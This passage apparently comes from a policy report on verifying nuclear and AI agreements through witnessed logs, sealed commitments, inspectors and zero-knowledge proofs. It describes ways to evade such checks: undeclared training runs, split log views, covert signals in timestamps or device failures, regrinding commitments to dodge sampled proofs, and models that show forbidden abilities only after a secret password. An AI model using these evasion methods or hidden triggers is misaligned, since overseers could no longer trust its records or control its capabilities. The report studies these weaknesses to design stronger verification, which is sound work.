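Committing early also helps because a state could later use its old commitments to show the history of a particular warhead, as Glaser and Philippe (2017) point out in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*. Philippe and colleagues suggest that states sign a new commitment at regular intervals and include the hash of the previous one. This creates a simple append-only chain, and a state that wanted to falsify its past would need to have started years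 earlier.

### Warheads that nobody declared

A state can still leave warheads out of the declaration. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), which contains the National Academies' chapter, describes the most straightforward way to cheat, which is to move some weapons to a secret facility and claim to have dismantled them long ago or never made them. The root would commit the state to this false declaration, and every inspection of a declared site could still succeed.

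Philippe and colleagues propose using challenges to find undeclared sites. If the United States suspected a site, it would send North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open the leaf for that location. If the site were in the declaration, both sides would wait for its regular inspection. If the leaf were empty, North Korea would have to allow a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden was happening at the site. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of exposure gives North Korea a reason to declare everything from the start.

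The strength of that reason depends on the United States' chances of finding the site by other means, such as satellites or informers. A missile base is hard to hide, but a few warheads would fit in an ordinary building. North Korea could also refuse the special inspection, and the escrow provides no way to force one. But the refusal would be harder to explain, because it would concern a specific place that North Korea had formally declared empty.

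Challenges also carry a risk for the state that answers them, because the United States could submit hundreds of coordinates to find out which ones are military sites. A treaty would probably have to limit the number of challenges. The United States would hesitate to make them too, because each one reveals something about its intelligence.

### A passport for each warhead

Warheads regularly leave for maintenance or change bases, which makes a declaration of sites harder to check. Perry and Daniil Zhukov propose a "passport" for each warhead, in which every event adds an entry with the time, place, status, operation and staff involved, plus the hash of the previous entry. The state sends its treaty partner a salted commitment to each new entry and keeps the entry secret. The partner cannot tell which commitments belong to the same warhead or how many warheads there are.

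Each commitment comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the entry follows from the previous one under the treaty's rules. For example, a rule might allow 72 to 80 hours for a rail journey between two Russian sites. If a blizzard delayed the train by a day, Russia could not produce the normal proof. It would mark the entry as an exception and reveal the field that gives the reason. The United States would then either accept the explanation or refer the matter to a joint commission.

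At agreed intervals, each side can ask the other to open particular fields of past entries. An answer can reveal more than the requested fields. For example, maintenance doesn't involve transport, so if Russia learns that a warhead was in Texas for maintenance, it also learns that the warhead's previous entry gives the same location.

The United States and Russia don't trust each other's hash functions, so the system applies both an American one (SHA-256) and a Russian one (GOST) and joins the results. A cheater would have to defeat both to swap one record for another. Joining the results does less for secrecy, because a leak from either function would be enough to reveal information about a record. Philippe and colleagues recommend more elaborate combinations that preserve every security property. Hash functions can also become insecure over time. In 2005 the National Academies cited SHA-1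 as a secure hash function, and researchers have since produced two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash. States would therefore have to renew commitments that they meant to keep sealed for decades.

The prototype needed about 37 minutes to prepare each proof on a cloud server with 64 gigabytes of memory, and the receiving state could check it in under 25 milliseconds. At 10,000 events a day, the rate Perry uses to estimate storage, a state would need about 260 such servers running constantly, but the receiving state would have to store only 22 gigabytes over 30 years.

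These costs are small for a nuclear power. It is harder to establish whether the entries describe real warheads. Perry argues that both governments keep their internal inventories accurate, because they could otherwise lose track of a weapon, and that a second, false inventory would be risky to maintain. This argument is reasonable for warheads already in the inventory, but it gives less assurance about a small stock that a government has deliberately left out. A team from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, including both authors, demonstrated the prototype to the US State Department in 2023. The team invented the prototype's treaty rules, though it had consulted retired officials who knew the two countries' inventory systems.

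### SLAFKA and other ledgers for nuclear material

Civilian nuclear material is less secret than warheads, and inspectors already receive regular reports about it. Several groups have tested whether a distributed ledger could improve those reports. In such a ledger, organisations each hold a copy of an append-only record and add to it under shared rules. The best-documented test is SLAFKA, which Finland's nuclear regulator STUK, the Stimson Center (a research institute in Washington) and the University of New South Wales launched in March 2020.

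Finland had practical reasons to be interested. According to the Stimson Center's report on the prototype, power companies sent reports to the European Commission by unencrypted email, and the national, European and international inspectorates did not compare their databases, so errors could go unnoticed for a long time. Finland was also building a repository more than 400 metres underground that would receive spent fuel for about a century. Inspectors will not be able to check the fuel once it is buried, so they will depend on the records.

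The network had six fictional participants: two power companies, the repository, and a national, a regional and a world regulator. The report does not identify who hosted the nodes, the computers that held the copies. The Stimson Center's *Safeguards Program Attends SLAFKA project kick-off* (2019) describes the project as a way to introduce the technology without compromising real data. The project therefore could not show whether organisations that distrust each other would accept one another's nodes.

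The ledger tracked batches of material. Participants recorded when they produced, imported, shipped, received, measured, divided or buried a batch, and how its contents changed in a reactor. When one company shipped fuel to another, the ledger marked the batch as in transit, and the recipient had to accept it before doing anything else with it. A recipient who then measured a different weight had to enter that separately. The two companies' records of a shipment therefore always matched, which STUK had previously checked by running a program by hand. Each new entry also cancelled the regulator's earlier verification of the batch until an inspector checked it again. Companies could see only their own material and incoming shipments.

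The project's own builders carried out the evaluation, which was favourable overall. They concluded that a ledger could meet the reporting and confidentiality rules and let inspectors see changes as they happened, instead of 30 to 60 days later. They acknowledged that "bad data" on a ledger is still incorrect and that inspectors would still have to visit. The prototype was not secure enough for real records. More importantly, only the participant who proposed an entry checked that it was valid, so in theory a participant could approve its own invalid entry. The builders had left out checks by other participants partly because nobody had worked out who should approve what.

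Much of the benefit came from putting everyone on one system, and the report acknowledges that an ordinary central database can do much of what a ledger does. The ledger's advantage is that several organisations hold copies, so one of them cannot quietly alter past records, which matters most for the buried fuel.

Other prototypes have explored different parts of the problem. *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019), from a US government laboratory, used a ledger to match shipments with receipts. *The SLUMBAT Demo of Blockchain Based Nuclear Safeguards* (Yu, Putra and colleagues, 2021) tested SLAFKA's predecessor on fuel supplies between two states, a case SLAFKA left out. Sandia National Laboratories simulated 75,000 cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in enrichment, at 11 facilities and found that its ledger could easily handle about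 150,000 shipments a year, so capacity is evidently not the obstacle.

Finland could not have adopted SLAFKA alone, because its nuclear reporting goes through Euratom, the European nuclear authority. The pandemic prevented the team from presenting the prototype there in person, and it planned to do so once travel resumed. As of June 2026, the newest item on the project's page, the Stimson Center's *SLAFKA Prototype*, was a press release from November 2021.

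## A log shared by rival states

SLAFKA's participants were fictional, so none had anything to gain by cheating. In an AI agreement between the United States and China, each government would expect the other to cheat if it could do so undetected. The most plausible log for such an agreement would combine witnessed logs, like those that already record web certificates, with sealed declarations, like those that arms-control researchers have designed for warheads.

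### Where the treaty proposals send their hashes

Most schemes for verifying an AI treaty begin with declared records. Under the scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, companies that own or use thousands of AI chips would confidentially report the chips and the models, data and code that ran on them. Inspectors would then check that the declared work took place and obeyed the rules, and that no large-scale work went undeclared. The study describes six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one layer could in principle support every check. But according to the study, states could probably get round the three technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems, so an early agreement would depend mostly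 on information from people.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that protected hardware hash a model's weights and code during training, testing and deployment, so an inspector can confirm that all three stages involved the same model. Developers often change a model between an outside test and its release, so the paper also suggests audit trails that would show whether one model is a slightly modified version of another.

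Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a register of training algorithms that might hold only each algorithm's hash and its owner's name. National regulators would read the code and publish a verdict on it, and would lose credibility if they approved an algorithm that later turned out to break the rules. They also describe a ledger inside the hardware that would record the hash of every model a chip loads into memory, and when. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study security processors attached to AI chips, and propose an international body with a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres.

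*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published to attract criticism, describes the system most similar to a transparency log. Taps hash all the traffic in and out of a group of AI servers and send the hashes to the rival government, while the company keeps the data. The rival government can later pick hashes at random and require the company to produce the matching data for checking. Readers are also asked whether the taps should sign the roots of an append-only Merkle tree, so that the company cannot drop hashes before they reach the rival government.

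None of these mechanisms publishes its records in an append-only log that other countries can check. Between two states, such a log would add little. If the United States signed each hash and sent it to China, and China signed a receipt, neither could later deny the exchange. A log becomes more useful as the number of parties grows. Thirty states would need 435 two-way exchanges, and a state could send different hashes to different partners without being caught unless the partners compared them. With a witnessed log, every state checks the same list.

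### One training run, entry by entry

Suppose an agreement requires laboratories to declare every training run above a certain size, and requires approval before anyone uses the resulting model, even inside the company that built it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests rules like these. Suppose also that an American laboratory plans a 13-week run on 20,000 chips in one data centre.

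| When | Entry | What everyone sees | What stays sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Declaration | Laboratory's name, entry number, deadline for finishing | Site, chip serial numbers, planned amount of computing, code, root of the training-data tree |
| End of each week | Checkpoint | Number of the declaration | Hash of the weights, data used, settings, chip time used |
| Before each safety test | Test plan | Consecutive number, deadline for a result | Test set, scoring program, pass mark |
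| After each safety test | Test result | Number of the plan, pass or fail | Full transcript |
| Before first use | Approved model | Hash of the weights, signature of the approving body | System prompt, filters and other settings |
| After an inspection | Verdict | Which entries inspectors opened, the outcome, both governments' signatures | Inspectors' report |

The laboratory commits to each sealed item using a separate random number for each, combines the commitments in a small Merkle tree and logs the root. It can then show inspectors the number of chips without revealing the code. The hash of the approved weights needs no random number, because nobody can guess billions of weights exactly. A compressed or fine-tuned copy gets its own entry, which names the model it came from.

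The checkpoint entries also let inspectors add up how the data centre spent its time, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting. Over 13 weeks, 20,000 chips provide 1.82 million chip-days. If the records that inspectors have checked account for 1.72 million, then 100,000 remain unexplained. A forbidden run that needs 300,000 chip-days is too large to hide in that remainder, but it could be spread across four such data centres, so inspectors have to total the unexplained chip-days for the whole country.

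Some weeks later, Chinese inspectors ask to see the checkpoint for week 7. They could follow the procedure in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, in which the secret data never leaves the laboratory's own data centre:

1. The laboratory loads the record, its random numbers, the saved weights and that week's data into a sealed group of computers with no ordinary outside connection.
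2. The computers check the record against the commitment in the log. They then repeat part of the week's training, starting from the week 6 checkpoint.
3. The United States, China and a third party each supply one set of these computers. The group releases a verdict only if all three sets agree, and the verdict reveals as little as possible.

A laboratory that cannot produce a record matching the commitment fails the check. If the repeated training gives a different result, the two governments have to investigate whether the laboratory lied or the equipment was at fault. Once they sign the outcome and add it to the log, other states can see that an inspection took place and how it ended.

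These entries cover training and testing but not how people use the approved model. For that, the draft calls for evidence of every step of computation, because a total for the whole data centre would not reveal a forbidden use of a permitted model. The taps would produce far too many hashes to log individually, but they could build their own tree and log its root once an hour, which comes to 8,760 entries a year for each group of servers.

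### Rivals as witnesses

Each state could run a log for its own developers. The operator would learn almost nothing from the sealed entries, and witnesses would catch it if it altered the log. It could still refuse entries, but a state that refused its own laboratories' declarations would only put itself in breach. A single log run by an international body would be simpler to read, but every country's record would stop if that body lost its funding or one government blocked its work.

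Seven states could act as witnesses for each log, for example the United States, China and five others, with any five countersignatures enough. This rule meets the condition 2*k* > *n* + *d* with two dishonest witnesses (10 > 9), so it would prevent a split view even if the United States and China worked together to deceive everyone else. The logs would also keep running if both refused to sign.

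A rival is a good witness because it has the most to lose from a split view. China would check every new American tree head itself and could easily keep a full copy of the log, so it would not have to trust anyone else to know that its own view was consistent. Its countersignature would assure the other states that China had seen the same log as they had. It would also prevent China from later claiming that an American declaration had arrived late or had never arrived.

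Aarne and Petrie describe the same principle for hardware. Two rival blocs each make a security processor to the same specification, every operation passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Countries outside the blocs can trust the device as long as the blocs do not collude. The five extra witnesses would also protect other states from collusion, but only if they acted independently. If three of them signed whatever Washington asked, there would be four dishonest witnesses, and the American log could show neutral states conflicting versions. The agreement would need to choose witnesses from several blocs.

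### What sealed entries still reveal

Salted commitments hide the contents of the records but not the number, timing or approximate size of the runs. Anyone who sees 13 weekly checkpoints knows that the run lasted 13 weeks. If satellite images suggest that the laboratory has about 100,000 chips, they can estimate that the run used at most about 9.1 million chip-days. Several test plans logged in quick succession would suggest to competitors that a release was near.

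Entries at fixed intervals would hide most of this. Each laboratory would add one training entry at the same hour every week, whether or not it had trained anything. The entry would be the root of a private tree with, say, 1,024 places. Dummy records would fill every place not taken by a real one, so in a week without training all 1,024 would be dummies. Each dummy would be a salted commitment to the word "empty", like the empty leaves in the nuclear scheme, so the laboratory could not later pass off a real record as a dummy.

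This secrecy gives a laboratory more time to alter its records. If it saves a checkpoint just after one weekly entry, it has almost a week to change the record before the next. Daily entries would shorten that to a day. The scheme also hides the number of safety tests, which outsiders ought to see. A public series of numbered test plans would expose a laboratory that tested a model twenty times and reported one pass, but if the plans were in private trees, only inspectors could count them. A reasonable compromise would be to hide the number of training records and publish the number of safety tests.

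The equipment can leak information as well. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the taps send hashes without timestamps, because somebody could hide a message in a timestamp's last digits. Both governments instead record when the hashes arrive. The company can forward the hashes in batches or at random moments, so that their timing reveals nothing. A device built by a rival could also break down on purpose to send one bit. The draft suggests that the parties agree on a limit for failures and investigate if there are more.

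Inspectors who open a declaration also learn where the data centre is, which an enemy could use to choose targets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats this risk as manageable and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

### How a state could cheat

A state that wants to cheat will look for the check it is most likely to pass, so a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest check, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues. A log's weakest check is the one meant to catch training runs that a state never declares.

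The log contains no trace of such a run. In a declared data centre, compute accounting or network taps might expose it. To find one in a secret data centre, inspectors would need a register of chips that leads them to missing hardware, or else satellites, spies or whistleblowers. According to Harack and colleagues, every agreement on nuclear weapons before 1987 relied on this kind of evidence, which each side gathered without the other's help. They doubt it would be enough for AI. Satellite images show roughly how large a data centre is but not what its chips are computing. A government that learns more from spies may have to keep it secret to protect them.

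A log would help a little to protect spies. Suppose American intelligence suspects that a Chinese laboratory disguised part of a run in May. If American inspectors open many entries at random every year, they can include the ones from May without revealing their suspicion. This works only for sites that have entries in the log, so it cannot help with a secret data centre.

Inspectors could also check that every model on the market traces back to a declared run, and ask about any that does not. They could not do this for a model that is kept secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that outsiders would struggle to detect two of the most important uses of advanced AI, AI research and hacking.

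A laboratory could instead declare its run but lie about it, for example by leaving out some of the data. As with a sealed warhead declaration, the laboratory would have to choose one lie before it knew what inspectors or employees would reveal. Inspectors could keep looking for years, and if each annual inspection had an independent 10% chance of exposing a particular lie, the chance of exposing it within ten years would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* adds that inspectors can recheck old records with better software, so a cheat would have to anticipate methods that nobody has invented yet.

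The draft uses a test of deterrence from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. The penalty must be more than ten times the gain if the chance of detection is 10%, but only about one and a half times the gain if it is 65%. This assumes that a penalty ten years later still matters, which may not be true if the forbidden model has given its owner a lasting advantage.

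A dangerous model can also go undetected even when its records are accurate. Harack and colleagues discuss models that show a forbidden ability only when the user enters a secret password. A laboratory could log such a model honestly, and the model might still pass every test. The researchers suggest that an agreement could subject registered algorithms to tests that inspectors develop later. The owner would then have to risk exposure or refuse a reasonable request.

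When a violation is discovered, a government may blame a company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests making each government responsible for reporting violations on its own territory, since it is likely to find them before foreign inspectors do. If it fails to report one, the other parties can suspect that it was involved. Logging these reports would prevent arguments about when a government first reported a violation.

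A state could also attempt a split view, showing different versions of its log to different parties. This is the only form of cheating that the log's own mechanisms can catch, because honest witnesses will countersign only one version.

A state's refusal to open an entry is harder to deal with, because the log shows which entry the state is withholding and when it made that entry, but nothing can force the state to open it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that in nuclear non-proliferation, other parties can presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has something to hide, and that an AI treaty could make refusal itself a breach. In unclear cases, the other side could ask for an explanation, carry out a focused investigation, demand that the data centre pause its work, or impose a partial penalty.

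Laboratories will sometimes fail to open an entry for honest reasons, because one damaged bit in a saved model changes its hash. A dishonest laboratory could use this as an excuse, and a laboratory with a damaged disk might look guilty. It would help if laboratories committed to a list of hashes, one for each gigabyte of the weights. If one hash out of 2,000 fails to match, the cause is probably damage, whereas nearly all of them will fail if the laboratory has substituted a model from a different run. A laboratory could still claim to have lost the entire file, so the agreement should require it to keep several copies.

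Finally, a state could withdraw. If it has to add an entry every week, the other parties will notice a missing entry within a week, well before the state could finish a 13-week run. They would keep copies of its log but could not read the unopened entries, and the state would keep whatever it had learned from inspecting others. The other parties could stop complying too, or respond with sanctions or export controls.

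### Why governments cannot refuse as browsers do

A browser can require logging because visitors reach a website through it. No foreign government has a similar position between a Chinese laboratory and its own researchers, or between the American army and its contractors, so none can reject an unlogged model that they use.

Governments could keep unlogged foreign models out of app stores, public contracts and cloud services, which would give companies that want to sell abroad a strong reason to log their products. But other countries can already see and test those products. The rule would not affect a model used only to automate its developer's own research, which may be the kind that worries rivals most.

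Chips could in theory block training runs that are not in the log. Harack and colleagues describe a licensing system in which hardware can be used for training only with a signed licence for a particular training plan. If the licence also had to contain an inclusion proof, an unlogged run could not start. They call the licensing system speculative because it is unclear whether anyone could build a mechanism that reliably restricts the hardware to the plan. A state that makes its own chips could also leave the mechanism out, so other countries would need inspectors in its factories, as Aarne and Petrie propose for their security processors.

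Military AI is the hardest case. An agreement could exempt it, but then a state could move any run it wanted to hide into a military programme. If the agreement covers military runs, their number and timing would be state secrets, so states would have to add entries to the log at fixed intervals to avoid revealing them.

Harack and colleagues expect that detailed rules for AI weapons will remain politically difficult to verify even after technical advances. They discuss a proposal for armed forces to record how they use such weapons and show later, perhaps after several years, that they followed the rules. Unless software could judge the records without revealing them, human evaluators would learn about the force's operations, personnel and equipment. For the near term, they give simpler advice: build AI data centres away from weapons sites so that inspectors can visit one without seeing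 the other.

### National registers and international talks

A government has much more power to refuse within its own borders. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers of the most capable AI models, like those governments keep for medicines, chemicals and products containing nuclear material. Before releasing a model to the public, its developer would report details such as its size, the computing power and data used to train it, its security measures and its test results. The developer would then have to confirm or update the entry twice a year. The register would not require a licence or set safety standards.

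Businesses would have to check that a model was registered before using it, and developers that failed to register would face fines based on their annual turnover. The duty to check resembles the browser's refusal of unlogged certificates, except that it is enforced by law instead of software. It too would not cover models that never leave the company that built them.

New York has made registration a legal duty. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026.

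An ordinary register is a database, and whoever controls it can change an old entry. McKernon and colleagues recommend keeping the information confidential, which also makes such changes harder for outsiders to notice. The agency could make them detectable without revealing the filings by logging a salted commitment to each filing and update. If a developer lowered its stated computing power after an accident, both versions would have left a commitment, and neither the developer nor a friendly official could remove the earlier one unnoticed. Other countries could witness the log without reading the filings. If those countries later signed a treaty, inspectors could check filings against years of dated commitments.

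On 25 September 2026 the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. Four days later, six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. Neither arrangement lets one country check another's training runs. Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a crash programme could make a small number of important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that a more robust system covering more of the world's chips would take one to three years of intense effort.

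## Cost and remaining trust compared with inspectors and cryptographic proofs

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁶ computing operations, and a laboratory declares that it trained its newest model with fewer. One H100 chip would take about 1.1 million days to perform that many operations, by the figures Shavit used for chip inspections. Another government could check the claim by sending inspectors, demanding a zero-knowledge proof, or relying on the laboratory's entries in a public log.

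A laboratory's claim to have used less than a given amount of computation is hard to check, because evidence of a computation shows only that it did at least that much. Someone also has to rule out extra computation that went into the same model, on the same chips or elsewhere.

### What inspectors see and what they cost

Inspectors can sometimes confirm that a run stayed under the limit without reading any secret files. If a data centre has 10,000 H100 chips and the run lasted 13 weeks, the chips could have supplied at most 910,000 chip-days, which is under the limit whatever they were doing. Twice as many chips could have exceeded the limit, so the inspectors would need job records, code or saved weights to find out how the laboratory used them. In both cases they would also have to check that the run did not start from a model trained somewhere else.

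An inspector can notice things that nobody recorded, such as a locked hall missing from the floor plan, a power line too large for the declared equipment, or an engineer whose account of the run differs from her manager's. Logs and proofs can't do this because they contain only what somebody put into them. Nuclear inspectors can also take environmental samples, which may pick up traces of undeclared material. Computing leaves no such residue once the chips move to another job, so AI inspectors would depend more on records and on being there at the right time.

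The International Atomic Energy Agency is the closest comparable body. It spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on nuclear verification, or over €500,000 for each of the 280 inspectors it had in 2021, because the money also pays for analysts, laboratories, cameras and travel. At the same rate, the 232 chip inspectors in Shavit's estimate would cost around €125 million a year.

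Inspectors' access to a site depends on politics. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a challenge inspection of another member's territory, but *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) points out that no state has ever invoked that right.

### What researchers have proved in zero knowledge

Anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof in seconds, but producing one for a large model is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang trace this to several causes in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). AI chips are fast because they use short, rounded numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic, often on much longer numbers. The proof must also account for every intermediate value in the computation. For one fine-tuning step on a seven-billion-parameter model, these values took up about 2.9 terabytes. The job fit on an 80-gigabyte chip only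 because the program handled one layer at a time.

The table shows some of the largest results. "Inference" means running a finished model.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Reported cost | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Inference | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | 71 to 93 times as long as the model normally takes to read the text | Yes |
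| Sable | Inference | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times as long as the computation | No |
| zkLLM | Inference | 13 billion | 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | Score on an auditor's test | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the parts measured | Yes, by design |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step | Yes |
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10 million (an image model) | 15 minutes | Yes |

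Anthropic's FlashProve is the most impressive of these. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100 chip, and the cost in the table comes from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). By default, though, each proof covers one token of the reply. Both FlashProve and Sable prove a version of the model converted to whole numbers, which does not always behave like the original. In Sable's case, the converted model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Unless a company served the converted model to its customers, its proofs would be about a slightly different model from the one they use.

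Song's own system tries to avoid the conversion by checking random samples of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still produce a valid proof. Stricter settings take more computation to prove. The proof shows only that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, not which chips did the work, so it could not show how a data centre spent its time.

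The result on testing comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which added up measurements of separate operations instead of timing a complete proof. A proved test score also does not show how the developer trained the model. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves training, but only for a small set of weights added to a fixed model. If its thousandfold slowdown applied to every step of a $100 million run, the proof would cost about $100 billion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated a slowdown of about 500,000 times for large runs, which would raise the cost to $50 trillion.

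*Beyond Training* (2026) assesses ways to govern AI models in use. It rates even proofs of inference as "Requires R&D" and finds that none of the four vendors it examined sold such proofs.

### A proposal for proving frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued in June 2026 that these estimates assume the wrong method. They propose proving random samples of the run instead of all of it:

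1. Before training, the laboratory publishes hashes of its training plan, its dataset and the starting weights, along with a maximum number of operations.
2. The auditor picks random items from the dataset. The laboratory trains for one step on them and proves that it followed the plan.
3. During the run, the chips hash intermediate results from every layer at every step, and the laboratory publishes the hashes in a chain. Network taps separately hash the traffic between machines.
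4. The auditor signs off a stretch of the chain, so that the laboratory can no longer change it, and only then reveals which results to check. The laboratory repeats that part of the work and proves that the results match the published hashes.
5. Each proof carries a running total of operations, and no valid proof exists if the total exceeds the maximum.

If 1% of the entries in a set of results are false and the auditor checks 4,605 at random, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^4605, or about 10⁻²⁰. Some checks for hidden computation need far fewer samples. If the laboratory trained on *a* times as much data as it declared, *Q* random checks of the data would expose it with probability

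1 − *a*^(−*Q*).

Seven checks are enough for a 99% chance of catching a laboratory that used twice the data it declared, and 49 are enough if it used 10% more than it declared. If the laboratory secretly ran extra steps, the taps would record more exchanges between machines than the chain accounts for.

Under the proposal, a $100 million run would cost an estimated $2–10 million more. Most of the increase comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order, so that the laboratory can repeat a step exactly. This slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in a test of a seven-billion-parameter model on eight chips. The proofs would cost about $326,000 for a broad set of checks, or $15,000–25,000 for the computation limit alone.

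These figures are mostly estimates for a system that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, which would be mid-2029. They list 13 open problems and consider the riskiest to be proving the backward pass, the half of a training step that calculates how to change the weights. Kaizen has done this for a small image model in exact arithmetic, but nobody has done it for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Many of the most capable models depend on one or both, so even an on-time proof of concept might not apply to them.

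Even a complete proof would cover only the declared run. As with Atlas, the laboratory could start from weights it had trained in secret, which would make the total too low. Requiring the starting weights to come from a public random number would help. The agreement would also have to say whether to count the computing another model used to write the training data.

### The cheap and expensive parts of a log

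Keeping the log itself takes very few resources. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026), a desktop-class processor built and signed a Merkle tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds. Making sure that each record had reached the disk before confirming it cut the rate from about 27,000 records a second to about 240. This slowdown would matter for a log of every answer a model gives, but not for a laboratory that adds one entry a week. Hashing the weights and running the witnesses also take few resources.

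The main cost of a transparency log is checking whether its entries are true. Fifty declared runs a year, with 20 entries each, would produce 1,000 entries, and one clerk could check that they arrived on time. To check the totals, an inspector has to open the sealed records and compare them with the data centre.

Protected hardware could do part of this work with a modest slowdown. Song cites measurements on an H100 chip in which protection slowed inference by 2.9% when the chip served 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it served one. However, the owner could still tamper with the hardware.

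The search for undeclared runs is likely to be the largest cost of any agreement, whether or not there is a log.

### The three methods compared

The table applies each method to the claim that the laboratory stayed under the limit. The log in the table has witnesses but no inspectors or protected hardware.

| | Inspectors | Log alone | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | Whether the chips could have exceeded the limit, and whether the records add up | That the laboratory declared a total by a certain date and has not changed it | That the declared run followed its plan and stayed under the limit |
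| What the laboratory reveals | The site, its chips and some records, to the inspectors | Hashes, and the number and timing of entries | Hashes, the limit, and the model's approximate size |
| What the other government reveals | Possibly its suspicions, through the sites it picks | Nothing | Which results it checks |
| Whom others must trust | The inspectors | The laboratory for the total, and enough witnesses | The proof software, and whoever installs and guards the taps |
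| Cost | Over €500,000 a year per inspector | Very little | 2–10% of the run's cost (estimate) |
| When it could be ready | About a year for a few data centres (estimate) | Now | Mid-2029 for a proof of concept (estimate) |
| Could it find an undeclared run? | Sometimes | No | No |

A log requires less trust than an inspector and less computing than a cryptographic proof, but a log alone is weaker than both at verifying a claim. It keeps a fixed record of the total that the laboratory reported, whereas inspectors and proofs test whether that total is true. Only a log whose entries come from protected hardware falls between inspectors and proofs, because readers then trust the hardware's maker instead of an inspector.

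### Useful first step or false assurance

The best argument for starting with logs is that nobody can add them later. If two governments reach an agreement in 2029, they will want to know about models trained in 2027 and 2028. By then each laboratory will have had years to alter its files, and only records with a dated commitment will be safe from rewriting. A laboratory can start logging now without a treaty or foreign inspectors, and without revealing any secrets.

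This argument assumes that the laboratory also keeps the files. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes. Thirteen weekly copies come to about 10 terabytes, which is easy to store, but a copy of every step in a run of 100,000 steps would need 81 petabytes. With weekly copies, an inspector who doubts one step may have to repeat up to a week of training to reach it. If a log begins without rules on what to keep, inspectors might end up with thousands of commitments that nobody can open.

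The best argument against logs is that people will assume a well-kept record has been checked. Beshane's project shows how easily this can happen. A published paper on its first version described zero-knowledge proofs, but the released software contained a dummy proof circuit and could not reproduce the speeds the paper reported. Beshane removed the circuit and now states that the system does not prove that a model ran as claimed. Outsiders rarely get such a candid correction, and a minister who hears that a laboratory's figures are "cryptographically secured" is unlikely to ask which property that refers to.

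Because a log is the cheap part of verification and the easiest to agree on, governments might announce one and postpone inspections indefinitely. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without any system of verification. An AI agreement with a log but no inspectors would be little better, though the log might lead people to trust it much more.

Defenders of logs can reply that the realistic alternative to a log today is an unverified statement, not an inspection. The European Union's AI Act, for example, treats general-purpose models trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, and it relies on developers to report their own totals. A logged total is no more likely to be true at first, but the developer cannot quietly revise it after an accident. This reply holds as long as the log adds to the checks that would otherwise take place, but not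 if a government cancels an inspection because the log exists.

Two precautions would reduce that danger. The log could display the status of every entry, such as "declared", "opened by inspectors" or "proved", so that readers can see which figures have not been checked. Beshane's software does something similar on a small scale, since each receipt shows whether the record has been saved to disk. Before the first laboratory starts logging, the agreement could also fix the number of entries that inspectors will open each year. If the parties cannot agree on that number, they should not describe the log as verification.

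### What proofs and inspections need from a log

A proof about a model needs a fixed commitment that identifies the model. Otherwise a laboratory could prove something about a small, harmless model and deploy another. The commitment also has to come before the test. In the protocol by Liang and colleagues, the laboratory commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so it cannot train the model on those questions. If the commitment is recorded in a witnessed log, other governments can confirm this order without having taken part.

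Proofs of random samples depend even more on timing. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider first commits to the results of every layer and then proves only a few. Song reports proving 5 of 163 blocks of a 70-billion-parameter model in about 21 minutes. But if the commitment alone determines which blocks are proved, a cheating provider can keep changing the commitment until none of the false blocks is chosen, which Song says takes 12.5 milliseconds. As in SciCheck, the remedy is to draw the blocks at random after the commitment is on record.

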